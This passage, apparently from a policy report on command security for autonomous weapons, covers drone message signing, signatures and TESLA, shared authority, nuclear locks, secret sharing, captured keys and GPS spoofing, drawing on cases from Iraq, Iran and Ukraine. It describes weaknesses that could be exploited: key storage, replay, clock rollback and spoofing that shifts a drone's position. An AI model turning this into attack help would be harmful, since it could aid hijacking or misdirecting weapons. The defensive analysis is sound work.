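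One practical reason for this leniency is that equipment that doesn't support signing must drop signed messages, so a mix of old and new devices would stop working together. PX4 also always accepts three kinds of unsigned message, which report the state of the radio, the positions of nearby aircraft and the risk of collision, because they matter for safety and may come from devices that can't sign. None of them is an order, but a false collision warning could presumably affect how a drone flies.

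PX4 accepts a new key only through a USB cable, which prevents a remote attacker from replacing the key. But it stores the key on a memory card, so an attacker with physical access to the card can copy the key or disable signing by removing the card.

Switching a drone off also weakens its protection against replay. MAVLink recommends saving the current timestamp at least once a minute. PX4 saves it only when someone loads a key or shuts the drone down properly, and most people pull out the battery instead, so after a restart the saved time is usually from the day someone loaded the key. A drone with no other source of time might then accept a command recorded on an earlier flight. MAVLink tells developers to use the time from satellite navigation if it is later than the saved one, which prevents this unless someone is jamming the satellite signal. Loading a new key before each mission would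 prevent it even then, because old recordings would have the wrong tags.

These are mostly weaknesses in configuration and storage. The tag itself is hard to forge. An armed force using MAVLink could require signing on every radio link and refuse to launch a drone without a key.

### Digital signatures

Anyone who can check an order with an authentication code can also forge one, because both use the same key. If an army loads the same key into a thousand drones and the enemy recovers it from one, the enemy can give orders to the other 999. The recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage was readable, and a shared command key stored the same way would have been too.

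A digital signature uses two keys. The controller signs an order with a private key, and the weapon checks it with the matching public key, which can't produce signatures. Someone who takes apart a captured weapon finds the public key but not the controller's private key, so they can't sign orders. If the weapon signs its reports to the controller with its own private key, they could still forge those reports, but that key should not work for orders.

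The public key needn't be secret, but the designers must stop anyone from changing it. If an attacker replaced it with their own and returned the weapon to service, the weapon would obey the attacker and reject its lawful controller. Signed orders also need a counter or timestamp, because otherwise an attacker could record a valid order and send it again. Theft is still a risk, since an attacker can target the private key and the people who hold it.

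Signatures are also longer than tags, which matters on a slow radio. On a link that carries 9,600 bits a second, the added data takes this long to send:

| What the sender adds | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| MAVLink 2 signing data | 13 bytes | 0.01 seconds |
| Common modern signature | 64 bytes | 0.05 seconds |
| Quantum-resistant signature (ML-DSA-44) | 2,420 bytes | 2 seconds |

A pilot's steering commands may go out dozens of times a second. This link could carry fewer than 19 signatures a second, even at 64 bytes each, and that would leave no room for the commands themselves. An autonomous weapon may need only a few orders per mission, so it can tolerate the delay more easily. A designer can also use both methods, signing the rare orders that start a mission or change its targets and putting authentication codes on the frequent messages.

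The longest signature is a precaution against quantum computers. A powerful enough one could derive the private key from the public key in the common 64-byte schemes, though nobody is known to have built one. The attacker would need the machine while the weapon was still in service, so the precaution matters most for weapons an army plans to keep for decades and can't easily update. No known quantum method threatens authentication codes with 32-byte random keys.

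Longer signatures are also more likely to be corrupted by radio interference, and a single wrong bit makes a signature invalid. If interference corrupts one bit in 10,000 at random, a 64-byte signature arrives intact about 95% of the time and a 2,420-byte one about 14% of the time. Error-correcting codes can repair many of the errors, but they make the message even longer.

### One order for many weapons

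Suppose a commander wants to send the same order to a thousand drones. If each drone has its own secret key, the control station must send a thousand tags, which takes five seconds on the slow link with MAVLink's 6-byte tags. If all the drones share one key, the station sends only one tag, but a single captured drone endangers all the others. One digital signature also works for all the drones, with the overhead shown in the table.

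Another method, TESLA (Timed Efficient Stream Loss-tolerant Authentication), uses ordinary authentication codes, but the controller reveals each key to everyone shortly after using it. The key must be useless by the time an attacker learns it.

1. The controller picks a random key, say key 1,000, and puts it through a one-way function to get key 999. The same function turns key 999 into key 998, and so on down to key 0. Going the other way, from key 0 to key 1, is infeasible.
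2. The controller loads key 0 into every weapon before launch, along with a timetable that assigns one key to each second.
3. In second 5, the control station broadcasts an order with a tag made from key 5. Each weapon checks its clock to confirm that key 5 is still secret, and stores the order without acting on it.
4. In second 7, the station broadcasts key 5. Each weapon puts it through the one-way function five times and confirms that the result is key 0. It then uses key 5 to check the tag, and obeys the order if the tag is correct.

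From second 7 onwards, anyone can make a valid tag with key 5, but the weapons reject any message for second 5 that arrives so late. A weapon that misses the broadcast of key 5 can compute it from any later key, which is useful on a bad link. A 10-byte tag and a 16-byte key take about 0.02 seconds to send, roughly a hundredth of the time the quantum-resistant signature takes. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, authenticates its navigation data with a version of this method.

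The delay makes TESLA a poor choice for an emergency recall, which a weapon should be able to check at once. An attacker could also jam the key after the order arrives, or fill the weapon's memory with junk messages that it cannot yet check. The greatest weakness is probably the clock, because if an attacker can set it back by ten seconds, the weapon will accept orders made with keys that are already public. A drone that sets its clock by unprotected satellite signals may be vulnerable to this attack.

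### Intercepted video and forged commands

In December 2008, US forces in Iraq captured a militant whose laptop contained video from American Predator drones. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* relays a Wall Street Journal report from a year later that militants had picked up the feeds with software available for $25.95. A defence official said there was no evidence that they could jam the drones' signals or take control of them, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*. In the terms used above, the militants were reading the signal. The unencrypted video is little evidence of how the drones checked their commands.

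The Journal reported that members of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had discussed the lack of encryption in 2004 and 2005, but officials assumed insurgents would not be able to exploit it. One officer said the main worry had been that an enemy would alter the video before commanders saw it. Encryption alone would not have reliably prevented that. A video feed that commanders use to choose targets needs an authentication code as much as their orders do.

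Similar interceptions are now common in Ukraine. In January 2026, an electronic warfare company of Ukraine's National Guard published footage of Russian drones it had brought down. ArmyInform's *Neutralized in midair* (2026) quotes the unit as saying it can sometimes see what is on the enemy's monitors. In July, the Russian state outlet Vesti carried a war correspondent's claim that a Russian soldier had watched live video from a Ukrainian drone undetected. Neither report shows that anyone steered the other side's drone. As 112.ua notes, a drone's video and its operator's commands travel as separate signals, which may be protected differently.

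Forged commands have worked too. An officer with the call sign Secret, whose unit helps defend Kyiv, told Laichter and Moroziuk (*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, 2026) that the unit poses as the operator of Russian drones and sends them false commands. For a time it sent a command to reconnect, which made a drone drop its original controller, fail to connect again and fall to the ground. If the account is accurate, the drones obeyed an enemy's command, which a working authentication code would have prevented. But the unit did not fly them anywhere, so the practical result was the same as with jamming.

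In Ukrinform's *SOF unit seizes Russian recon drone in Chernihiv region*, which probably predates 2025, Ukrainian special forces say they took control of a Russian Takhion reconnaissance drone and landed it in good condition on Ukrainian-held territory. The only method their statement mentions is an "electronic warfare system". That system could have sent forged commands, but false navigation signals or a drone that lands by itself when it loses contact might have produced the same result.

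Other incidents that look like hacking are probably jamming, which authentication does not prevent. In June 2025 a Russian Molniya-2 strike drone lost control and crashed as a Ukrainian interceptor approached. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Disables Russian Molniya Strike UAV with Electronic Warfare* suggests that the Russian drone's transmissions revealed its frequency and that the interceptor carried a small jammer tuned to it. Russian channels had reported similar losses since March.

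Public reports from 2025 and 2026 include many cases of disabled drones, some of intercepted video and at least one credible account of forged commands, but no well-documented case of one side flying the other's armed drone to a new target. Militaries have good reason to keep such a success secret. In Forces News' *New electronic warfare arms race to hijack enemy drones*, Thomas Withington, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, says that some countries may already be able to hijack drones but do not want to talk about it. He calls hijacking "fiendishly challenging" because the attacker has to obtain and understand very complex code, then do both again after the enemy issues a fix. He expects AI to reduce the time this takes.

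Forging a command is much harder on some drones than on others. If a drone does not check its commands, an attacker may only need to know the message format. Alhawi and colleagues gained full control of some civilian drones and crashed others, and in a 2019 competition they carried out a successful attack with an antenna and a Raspberry Pi, a computer that hobbyists use. Janes says that larger military drones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, generally have strong encryption and secure links. Attackers could still get in through the ground station, a software update or a supplier.

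112.ua reports that stronger protection may be impractical for cheap drones given how chaotic the fighting is. It also may not seem worth the trouble, because a drone that flies for twenty minutes and then explodes gives an enemy little time to use a forged command. Short flights offer less protection when a stockpile of autonomous weapons shares one radio design, because an attacker could study the design for months before using what they found.

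### Replacing the radio with a cable

Both sides in Ukraine have increasingly replaced their drones' radio links with fibre-optic cable, which is thinner than fishing line and carries the video and the commands. The Atlantic Council says that fibre-optic drones have a range of over 30 kilometres and that Russia's fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth.

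Armies adopted the fiber-optic cable mainly to escape jamming, but it also keeps out forged radio commands. The drone has no radio receiver for orders, so a remote attacker has to find another way in. Someone near the cable can still disable the drone. According to Euromaidan Press' *Surprisingly, Russian soldiers used scissors to down a Ukrainian fiber-optic drone* (2025), Russian soldiers brought one down in 2025 by cutting its cable with scissors, though they probably could not do so widely. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) notes that the cable can also snag or become visible.

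Such failures have led some designers to put the radio back. Khomenko's *Ukraine Unveils Dual-Control FPV Drone That Stays Online* describes a Ukrainian drone with fibre-optic and radio control in parallel, so that one can take over if the other fails. This makes the drone more reliable, but it also gives an attacker a radio channel for sending commands to the drone. An enemy who cuts the cable might then be able to try forging radio commands, unless they carry an authentication code.

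A cable suits a drone with one pilot much better than a large autonomous force, because every drone in the force would need its own cable back to a ground station. A cable also proves only that a command came from the other end of the line, so if the drone makes no further check, anyone who captures the ground station can fly it.

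## Who can issue a valid command: keys, shared authority and captured weapons

A weapon that authenticates its orders accepts any order made with the right key, no matter who holds the key. Valid orders can come from a soldier who captures a control station with the key still loaded, a technician who has copied the key, or a general who has decided to overthrow the government. An army therefore has to limit what each key can do and who can use it, and be able to cancel the keys it loses.

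### Different keys for different orders

If one key authorizes every order, an operator who only needs to move a drone can also start an attack. Security engineers avoid this by following the principle of least privilege, which gives people only the permissions their job requires. They usually attach permissions to roles, such as operator or unit commander, instead of to named people. This practice, called role-based access control, lets a new officer take over a role without anyone rewriting the rules.

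An army with autonomous weapons might divide the orders like this:

| Order | Who may give it | Limit that the weapon checks |
|---|---|---|
| Move | One operator | Stay inside the approved flight area |
| Arm | An operator and the unit commander together | Only after launch and away from friendly bases |
| Change target area | The unit commander and a superior, with more approvals for a larger area | The new area expires after a few hours |
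| Fire | The unit commander | Only approved target types inside the target area |
| Stop | Any operator or commander in the unit | Only that unit's weapons |

A "fire" command usually gives an autonomous weapon permission to start choosing and attacking targets, rather than ordering it to shoot at a particular vehicle. The command that changes the target area therefore needs at least as much protection as the fire command. If a drone already has permission to attack, someone who can redraw its target area to include a parliament building doesn't need to send a fire command.

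Digital signatures can enforce such a table. Each weapon stores the public key of a central authority, which signs a certificate for every officer. The certificate contains the officer's public key, the orders that key may sign and an expiry time. The officer sends it with each order, and the weapon checks both. The weapon rejects a fire order signed with an operator's key, even though the signature is genuine. The weapon itself has to make this check, because if the control station merely hides the fire button from operators, malicious software on the station can still send the order.

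The authority that signs certificates can give any role to anyone, including its own staff. Its key is therefore more dangerous than the key that signs fire orders, and an army should not let one administrator use the certificate-signing key alone.

A stop order can be dangerous, because someone who could stop the whole fleet could clear the way for plotters who keep a few weapons running. One person should be able to stop a malfunctioning unit at once, but stopping the entire force should require several people. Forethought recommends a hard-coded remote off-switch that does not depend on a neural network behaving well. That switch would need the same protection.

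### How nuclear forces lock their weapons

Armies have worked on this problem longest with nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, coded locks inside the weapon, for all US nuclear weapons in Europe. American inspectors had found allied aircraft on German and Turkish runways carrying usable American bombs, guarded by a single young American sentry. Other weapons were close enough to the border for an invading army to overrun. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, says the locks were meant to prevent the use of weapons that fell into the wrong hands and had nothing to do with disloyal American launch crews.

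The lock keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the code. The earliest versions were three-digit combination locks, and the latest known type takes 12 digits. Someone who entered a four-digit code every five seconds could try all 10,000 combinations in about 14 hours, so later locks limit the number of wrong tries. If a lock allowed ten guesses at a six-digit code, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it.

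To stop a thief from wiring around the lock, designers also buried it deep inside the weapon and made the weapon disable itself if anyone tampers with it. A disabled weapon has to go back to the factory. Codes can also separate possession from control. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not operate the weapons, because they depended on locks and command systems that Russia controlled.

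The two-person rule deals with the insiders. For American Minuteman missiles it works like this:

1. A launch order arrives with an authentication code.
2. Two officers open a safe that has two locks. Each of them can open only one.
3. They take out a sealed envelope, the sealed authenticator, and compare the code inside with the one in the order.
4. If the codes match, each officer inserts a launch key, and they turn the keys at the same time. The keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both.
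5. A crew in another launch centre has to verify the order and turn its keys too.

A rogue officer would therefore need three accomplices, two of them at another site. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines the aim more broadly, as ensuring that "no lone individual has unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive. The US Department of Defense also bars people with "Sigma 14" clearance, which covers ways of defeating a nuclear weapon's protections, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

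These safeguards restrain the people who carry out an order, but not the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. The crews check that the order is authentic but have no procedure for judging whether it is sane or lawful. Harold Hering, an Air Force major, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

### The launch code of eight zeros

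A code lock only restrains people who don't know the code. Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, says that until 1977 crews had to check that a panel was set to 00000000 before they could launch, and that every crew knew this. *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (Nextgov, 2014) reports that the Air Force denied this to the House Armed Services Committee in 2014, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

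Blair's documents support him on the setting of the panel. According to a 1973 technical manual he quotes, the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions, and he says the launch checklist had no step for entering another code. The Air Force's denial might be literally true if it means that nobody ever enabled a missile for a real launch, but that would not answer Blair's point. He also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, as saying that a 1977 programme removed the launch enable code from the launch centres, so the crews had the code on site before then, whatever its digits were.

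From 1977 the code came with the launch order, so a crew could no longer unlock its missiles without an order. According to Blair, the command wanted to save money with fewer crews and let one officer sleep on duty, so it needed a safeguard for when only one officer was awake.

In a 2004 reply to a note by Blair, Bellovin points out that this panel controlled the missile, so it was not a permissive action link, which is inside the warhead. He was not particularly surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent a launch in wartime. Some of the resistance was political. *When your security is too secure* (2025), a post to a cryptography mailing list, says that senior generals took Kennedy's order as a sign that he distrusted them. Officers who expect a lock to fail in a war have a reason to defeat it in peacetime, and the same could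 happen with autonomous weapons.

### Splitting a key into shares

Some early nuclear locks split the combination between two people. This makes the code easier to guess, because someone who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try. Ordinary padlocks become impractical for larger groups. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir retells a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open, but no five can. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

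Shamir's method uses arithmetic instead of locks. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. For example, 13 becomes 2.

1. The person setting up the scheme picks a random multiplier, here 3, and writes f(x) = 7 + 3x.
2. Officer 1 receives f(1) = 10. Officer 2 receives f(2) = 13, which becomes 2. Officer 3 receives f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.
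3. Later, Officers 1 and 2 compare shares. Going from 10 to 2 is a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, so the multiplier is 3.
4. They step back from f(1) to f(0) and get 10 − 3 = 7.

The other pairs get the same answer. Officers 2 and 3 see a change of 3 and subtract it twice from 2, which gives −4, or 7. Officers 1 and 3 see a change of −5, or 6, over two steps, so the multiplier is again 3.

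An officer with only one share learns nothing about the secret. Officer 1 knows that f(1) is 10, which fits a secret of 7 with a multiplier of 3, but also a secret of 0 with a multiplier of 10 or a secret of 4 with a multiplier of 6. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one multiplier, and all the multipliers were equally likely. A faster computer doesn't help, because the share doesn't contain the missing information. Real systems use a number far larger than 11 so that nobody can guess the secret.

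Requiring three officers instead of two adds an x² term to the formula, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. If any three of five shares are enough to recover the key, an army can lose two to accidents and still have enough, and an enemy who steals two learns nothing about the key.

The army can also replace the shares without changing the secret. With the new formula 7 + 5x, the officers' shares become 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole Officer 1's old share, 10, and later steals Officer 2's new share, 6, will calculate a secret of 3 instead of 7. If the army replaces the shares regularly, a thief has to collect enough of them before the next change. The officers have to destroy their old shares, since two of those would still reveal the secret.

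Some people can hold more shares of a key than others. Shamir gives the example of a company that needs three shares to sign a cheque. Each executive holds one share, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. This may suit a company, but an army that copied it would let its head of state command the weapons alone, and so use them to carry out a coup.

### Signing without assembling the key

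Secret sharing is vulnerable when officers combine their shares to sign an order, because the computer they use briefly holds the whole key. Malicious software on that computer can copy the key, allowing an attacker to sign later orders without the officers.

Threshold signatures avoid this. Each officer's device uses its share to compute part of a signature, and a computer adds the parts together. In the example above, the key is twice Officer 1's share minus Officer 2's share, which is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. Suppose signing an order means multiplying the key by a number computed from the order, say 4. With the whole key, the result would be 7 × 4 = 28, or 6 modulo 11. With threshold signatures, Officer 1's device computes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, and Officer 2's computes −2 × 4 = −8. Both equal 3 modulo 11, so the parts add up to the same result, 6, without anyone calculating the key.

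This toy version is insecure because anyone who sees the results can find the shares by division. Real schemes hide the shares by adding random numbers that the signers generate together. The signers can also create the key jointly, so that the whole key is never in one place, even at the start.

A weapon needs no new software to check a threshold signature if the signature is interchangeable with an ordinary one, because it can use a single public key as usual. Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask for schemes with this property in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is collecting designs for public analysis. NIST was still hosting preview talks in October 2026, so a standard is probably some way off. NIST's guidance also does not cover national security systems, so a military would have to approve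 its own version.

An army could start sooner by having each officer sign separately and programming the weapon to require three valid signatures. Three signatures take longer to send than one, about six seconds on the slow radio link if they are quantum-resistant, but a rare order can usually wait that long. Separate signatures also let the weapon apply a rule such as "two officers and a judge", because each signature identifies its signer. An ordinary threshold signature proves only that enough people signed. But each weapon has to store an up-to-date list of approvers, and an attacker who can change the list can add their own approvers.

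### Orders from a head of state or a general

Cryptography can require several people to approve an order, but someone has to decide which people. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* cites a 1992 Time magazine report that Russia's nuclear weapons required approval from two of three parties: the president, the defence minister and the defence ministry. This rule might not stop one person from acting alone. The minister runs the ministry and so might control two of the three votes, and a president who can dismiss the minister might control all three.

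Forethought proposes two ways to prevent one person from commanding enough autonomous weapons for a coup. In the first, each junior officer controls a small group of weapons, and a general can reach the whole force only by giving orders to those officers. This preserves the old safeguard that people can refuse orders. But it requires many officers whom the machines would otherwise make unnecessary, and a government that wants to save money may not keep them for long.

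In the second, large groups of weapons need the joint approval discussed earlier, with a possible court veto. The bigger the change in objectives, the more people have to approve it. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any domestic uprising to human soldiers.

A judicial veto could work in two ways. If the weapon requires a judge's signature to accept an order, coup plotters would have to capture or coerce a judge. If the order takes effect unless the court objects within, say, an hour, they only have to cut the court's communications for that hour. The first version is much safer against a coup, but it also gives an enemy a way to paralyse the army by attacking the court.

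The appointment of approvers also needs protection, because a president who can replace three approvers could have three valid signatures the next day. Weapons could be designed to accept a new approver only if most of the existing ones sign the change, perhaps after a delay of several weeks. Some of the approvers should also owe their jobs to someone other than the president, such as the legislature.

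The obvious military objection to shared authority is that it is slow. A commander facing a missile attack may have only seconds, and an enemy could win by killing or isolating the approvers. The Pentagon once had a similar, reasonable worry about nuclear locks.

Much of the delay from requiring approval is avoidable because approvers don't have to judge every shot. They can approve a mission in advance, with an area, target types and a time limit, and the weapons can then react within those limits as fast as their software allows. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could have standing permission to do only that. Most of the delay would then fall on new missions and larger target areas, including an order to turn the army on the capital.

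Having spare approvers also makes a valid order more likely to go through. If each approver has a 90% chance of answering in time, an order that needs three particular people goes through 73% of the time, while one that needs any three out of five goes through 99% of the time. These figures assume that approvers fail independently, which would not be true if an enemy knocked out the capital's communications. Shamir notes that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

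Commanders will probably want an exception for emergencies, which is a harder problem. Anyone planning a coup can declare an emergency, so an exception that lets one person command the whole force undoes the rule. Forethought warns that in a crisis governments may rush weapons into service without enough safeguards. A narrower exception could let a single commander use weapons against incoming missiles and drones for an hour, but not against people or buildings. Some ground attacks would still have to wait for approval, and an army might lose a battle because of it. Whether protection against a coup is worth that risk depends on how likely a coup seems, and countries at war will probably judge that differently from countries at peace.

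### Keys on captured weapons

Shared authority protects the keys that sign orders, but the weapons carry keys too, and the enemy will capture some of them. The recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia drone was readable. A crash doesn't reliably destroy stored data, since forensic specialists can recover it from the memory chips of damaged drones.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane, which then made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) reports that the crew wiped the memory of the encryption devices and threw some key material out of the hatch, but left 16 keys behind. The military replaced all of that day's keys within 15 hours. One other key took nearly two weeks to replace, because it authenticated GPS data for 250,000 users worldwide and the military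 had to notify them all first.

The EP-3 also carried almost a month's worth of keys for later dates, which it did not need on the flight. The crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, but only one of them had ever practiced destroying secrets in flight. The official *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* still rated the damage to America's cryptographic products and methods as low, mainly because their designers had expected to lose some devices.

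An autonomous weapon has no crew to wipe its memory, so it must protect its own keys. A tamper-resistant chip stores the key and does the calculations that use it, so the key never reaches the weapon's main computer. Sensors around the chip can trigger it to erase the key if someone opens the case. A good laboratory with enough time and enough captured samples may still extract the key, so the chip mostly provides time to cancel the key.

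*A chip that scrambles* (Newell, 2017) describes the US Air Force's Mini Crypto, an encryption module about the size of a cracker that the Air Force called "losable". The module generates a new key for each session. Shephard Media's *Viasat, USAF complete Mini Crypto PPR* says this removes the burden of tracking and retrieving units, which traditional military encryption equipment imposes. Someone who captures a working unit might still be able to start a session with it until its owner blocks it.

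Some cheap drones have a cruder defence. DroneLife, a drone news site, reports that Ukrainian developers have put malware in their drones that can burn out USB ports or lock the system when Russian forces try to examine them. This can hinder a careless captor, but it is much less useful against a laboratory that never runs the drone's own software.

Giving each weapon its own key keeps one captured drone from endangering the rest. The control station doesn't need to store thousands of keys, because it can compute each one from a master key and the weapon's serial number. But anyone who steals the master key can compute them all, so it should be kept in a guarded device and never on a weapon. Keys can also be set to expire when the mission ends, so that they are useless by the time a laboratory extracts them.

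Cancelling a key before it expires is called revocation. If an enemy captures a drone, the controller tells the other drones and the ground stations to ignore the captured drone's messages, so the enemy can't use it to send them false reports. If an enemy steals a commander's key, the controller has to tell every weapon to stop obeying commands made with that key. Weapons that are out of contact won't receive this instruction and will go on accepting the stolen key, and the enemy may be jamming the radio to block it.

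Expiry times are the main way to limit the use of a stolen key, because they work even when a revocation message can't reach the weapon. If a commander's certificate lasts 24 hours, a thief has at most 24 hours to use the key on a weapon that has lost contact. A one-hour certificate cuts that to one hour, but the controller has to send a new certificate every hour, and an hour of jamming leaves the weapon without a valid commander. The weapon also needs a clock that an attacker can't turn back. A drone that flies without a receiver can't receive revocations or new certificates, so its mission needs a time limit.

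### Custody of thousands of cheap weapons

Nuclear custody works partly because a country has relatively few warheads and will spend heavily to guard them. Neither is true of cheap drones. The Australian Army Research Centre writes that the ability to design, build and adapt uncrewed systems quickly has become decisive on the battlefield, and that their low cost upsets the traditional economics of war. A rule that adds an hour of work to each weapon may be trivial for a warhead but unacceptable for a drone that a soldier expects to use once.

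Loading a new key by cable into each of 10,000 drones, at five minutes per drone, takes more than 800 hours of work, and twice that if two people have to be present. Soldiers near the front also have to store the drones in cellars and vehicles, where nobody can enforce a two-person rule. Units will therefore be tempted to load one key into every drone and leave it there, which is the worst choice if the enemy captures a drone.

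The nuclear safeguard of having a weapon disable itself is easier to copy in drones because they are cheap. A warhead that disables itself has to go back to a specialised plant, so a false alarm is very expensive. An army can throw away a drone that has erased its key by mistake, provided that this doesn't happen to many at once.

The army can also guard the keys instead of the drones. Drones could be stored with no mission and no command key, and would not arm until a launch unit loaded both. The two-person rule would then apply to a few hundred launch units instead of tens of thousands of drones. A thief who emptied a depot would get airframes and explosives, which are still dangerous, but not drones ready to accept commands. This arrangement would hinder soldiers who need to launch quickly under fire, and who may have lost the launch unit or the second person.

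## False signals and instructions that enter through the sensors

A drone that rejects every forged order can still attack the wrong place. It uses satellite signals to work out where it is and camera images to identify what is in front of it. Most of these inputs carry no proof of origin, so an attacker who falsifies them can mislead the drone without having the commander's key.

False signals can also undermine the limits in a genuine order. A rule such as "fire only inside area 7" depends on the drone's own estimate of its position. If a false signal shifts that estimate by five kilometres, the drone will apply the rule to an area five kilometres from the intended one. A drone that looks for propane tanks, as the ones in Zaporizhzhia apparently did, might then find them at a petrol station outside area 7.

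### How a false satellite signal shifts a position

Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS and the European Galileo, broadcast their positions and the exact time. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it has to work out its three coordinates and the slight error in its own clock.

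A simpler, one-dimensional case shows how spoofing works. A drone on a straight line between two transmitters has to find only its position and its clock error. If both signals arrive one microsecond late, the receiver corrects its clock by a microsecond and leaves the position unchanged. But if the left signal arrives a microsecond late and the right one a microsecond early, the receiver calculates a position 300 metres too far to the right. A spoofer chooses false delays that make the receiver calculate the position the spoofer wants.

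The format of civilian satellite navigation signals is public, so anyone with the right equipment can generate them. The real signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a spoofer can overpower them. If this makes the position jump, the receiver can detect it. A careful spoofer avoids the jump by first matching the real signals and then slowly shifting its own.

### The Texas tests of 2012

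On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team tested a spoofer on a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012). The drone, a Hornet Mini, was about 1.5 metres long and typical of those police forces used. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

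The false signals captured the drone's receiver immediately and indicated that the drone was climbing, so its autopilot descended to compensate. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control. Together, this test and others at the university showed that the team could briefly control a drone in all three dimensions.

Shepard and colleagues concluded that it is easy to make a drone crash by feeding it false positions but hard to control it finely. Once the autopilot relied on those positions, the spoofer's operator had to steer the drone, which required knowing its true position to within metres in real time. The operator would also have needed a model of how the autopilot reacts and an estimate of its intended destination.

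The team spent less than $1,000 on the device, according to a Marine Corps Times item on the website of the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, but building it took specialized expertise. The team estimated that more than a hundred university researchers worldwide could have built one from scratch within a year. Software has since made that expertise easier to acquire.

### The RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA had been flying from Afghanistan. In the Christian Science Monitor article *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications so that it switched to autopilot, then fed it false GPS positions until it landed in Iran at what its navigation system registered as its home base. The landing site and the home base differed in altitude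 by a few metres, which would explain the damage to the drone's underside.

American officials blamed a malfunction. A congressional official familiar with the CIA's review told Fox News that the cause was a US technical problem, not Iranian interference (*US data in Iranian hands after downed drone*), but the review could not reproduce the malfunction. Officials also said there was no evidence of hacking, though Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) remarks that it is unclear how they would know.

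The Texas test, six months later, makes the engineer's story more plausible but leaves large gaps. The Hornet Mini used civilian GPS, whereas the RQ-170 should have used encrypted military signals, which are far harder to fake. Some experts guessed that Iran had jammed the military signals and that the drone fell back on civilian ones. Others pointed out that it navigated mainly with inertial sensors, which don't use radio. A landing also requires much finer control than the Texas team achieved. Iran may instead have jammed the link and benefited from a fault, or from how the drone behaved after losing contact. Nobody has published evidence that settles the question.

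### Spoofing in the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine now both spoof satellite navigation on a large scale. Ukraine's best-known system, Lima, jams satellite signals and sends false ones. The company Cascade Systems developed it with a military unit called Night Watch. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new air defense system convinces Russian missiles they are in Peru* cites a Politico report that Lima jammed more than 20,500 Shahed attack drones in 18 months. A station costs about €58,000 to make, and a large city needs 30 to 100 of them, which together cost roughly as much as one Patriot interceptor missile.

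Lima's makers also say that it works on the Kinzhal, one of Russia's fastest missiles. In *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*, the commander of Night Watch told the Kyiv Independent that only one of 59 Kinzhals had landed on target after the unit put up its stations. *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles* (Hubina, 2026) reports Cascade's own count of 58 Kinzhals by April 2026, including 26 in the first three months of the year, and 33 diverted cruise missiles. The two counts agree, but they come from partners in the same project who both have reasons to advertise it.

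Ukraine's success with electronic warfare has also risen and fallen, and the analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage is temporary. In late 2024, Ukraine attributed the loss of 45% of Russian drones over two months to electronic warfare, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. By July 2025, newer Shaheds had extra satellite receivers that resisted jamming, and a Night Watch representative told the newsletter Trench Art (2025) that Ukraine was losing the contest.

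Most of these cases aimed only to make the weapon miss. Russia's spoofing in the Baltic comes closer to turning weapons against someone else. Lithuania says that transmitters in the Russian territory of Kaliningrad have steered Ukrainian long-range drones into NATO countries. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 such transmitters in May, up from three at the start of 2025, and that they could reach 450 kilometres. One stray drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and a NATO jet shot down another over Estonia on 19 May. *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that the interference was still affecting Ukrainian drones in November.

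No public evidence shows that Russia chose the oil depot. Pushing a drone off course requires only a strong false signal, but bringing it down on a particular building would require the kind of tracking the Texas team found difficult. A state with radar along the drone's route could probably do some of that tracking, so it would be unwise to assume that nobody can aim a spoofed drone.

### Checking a position

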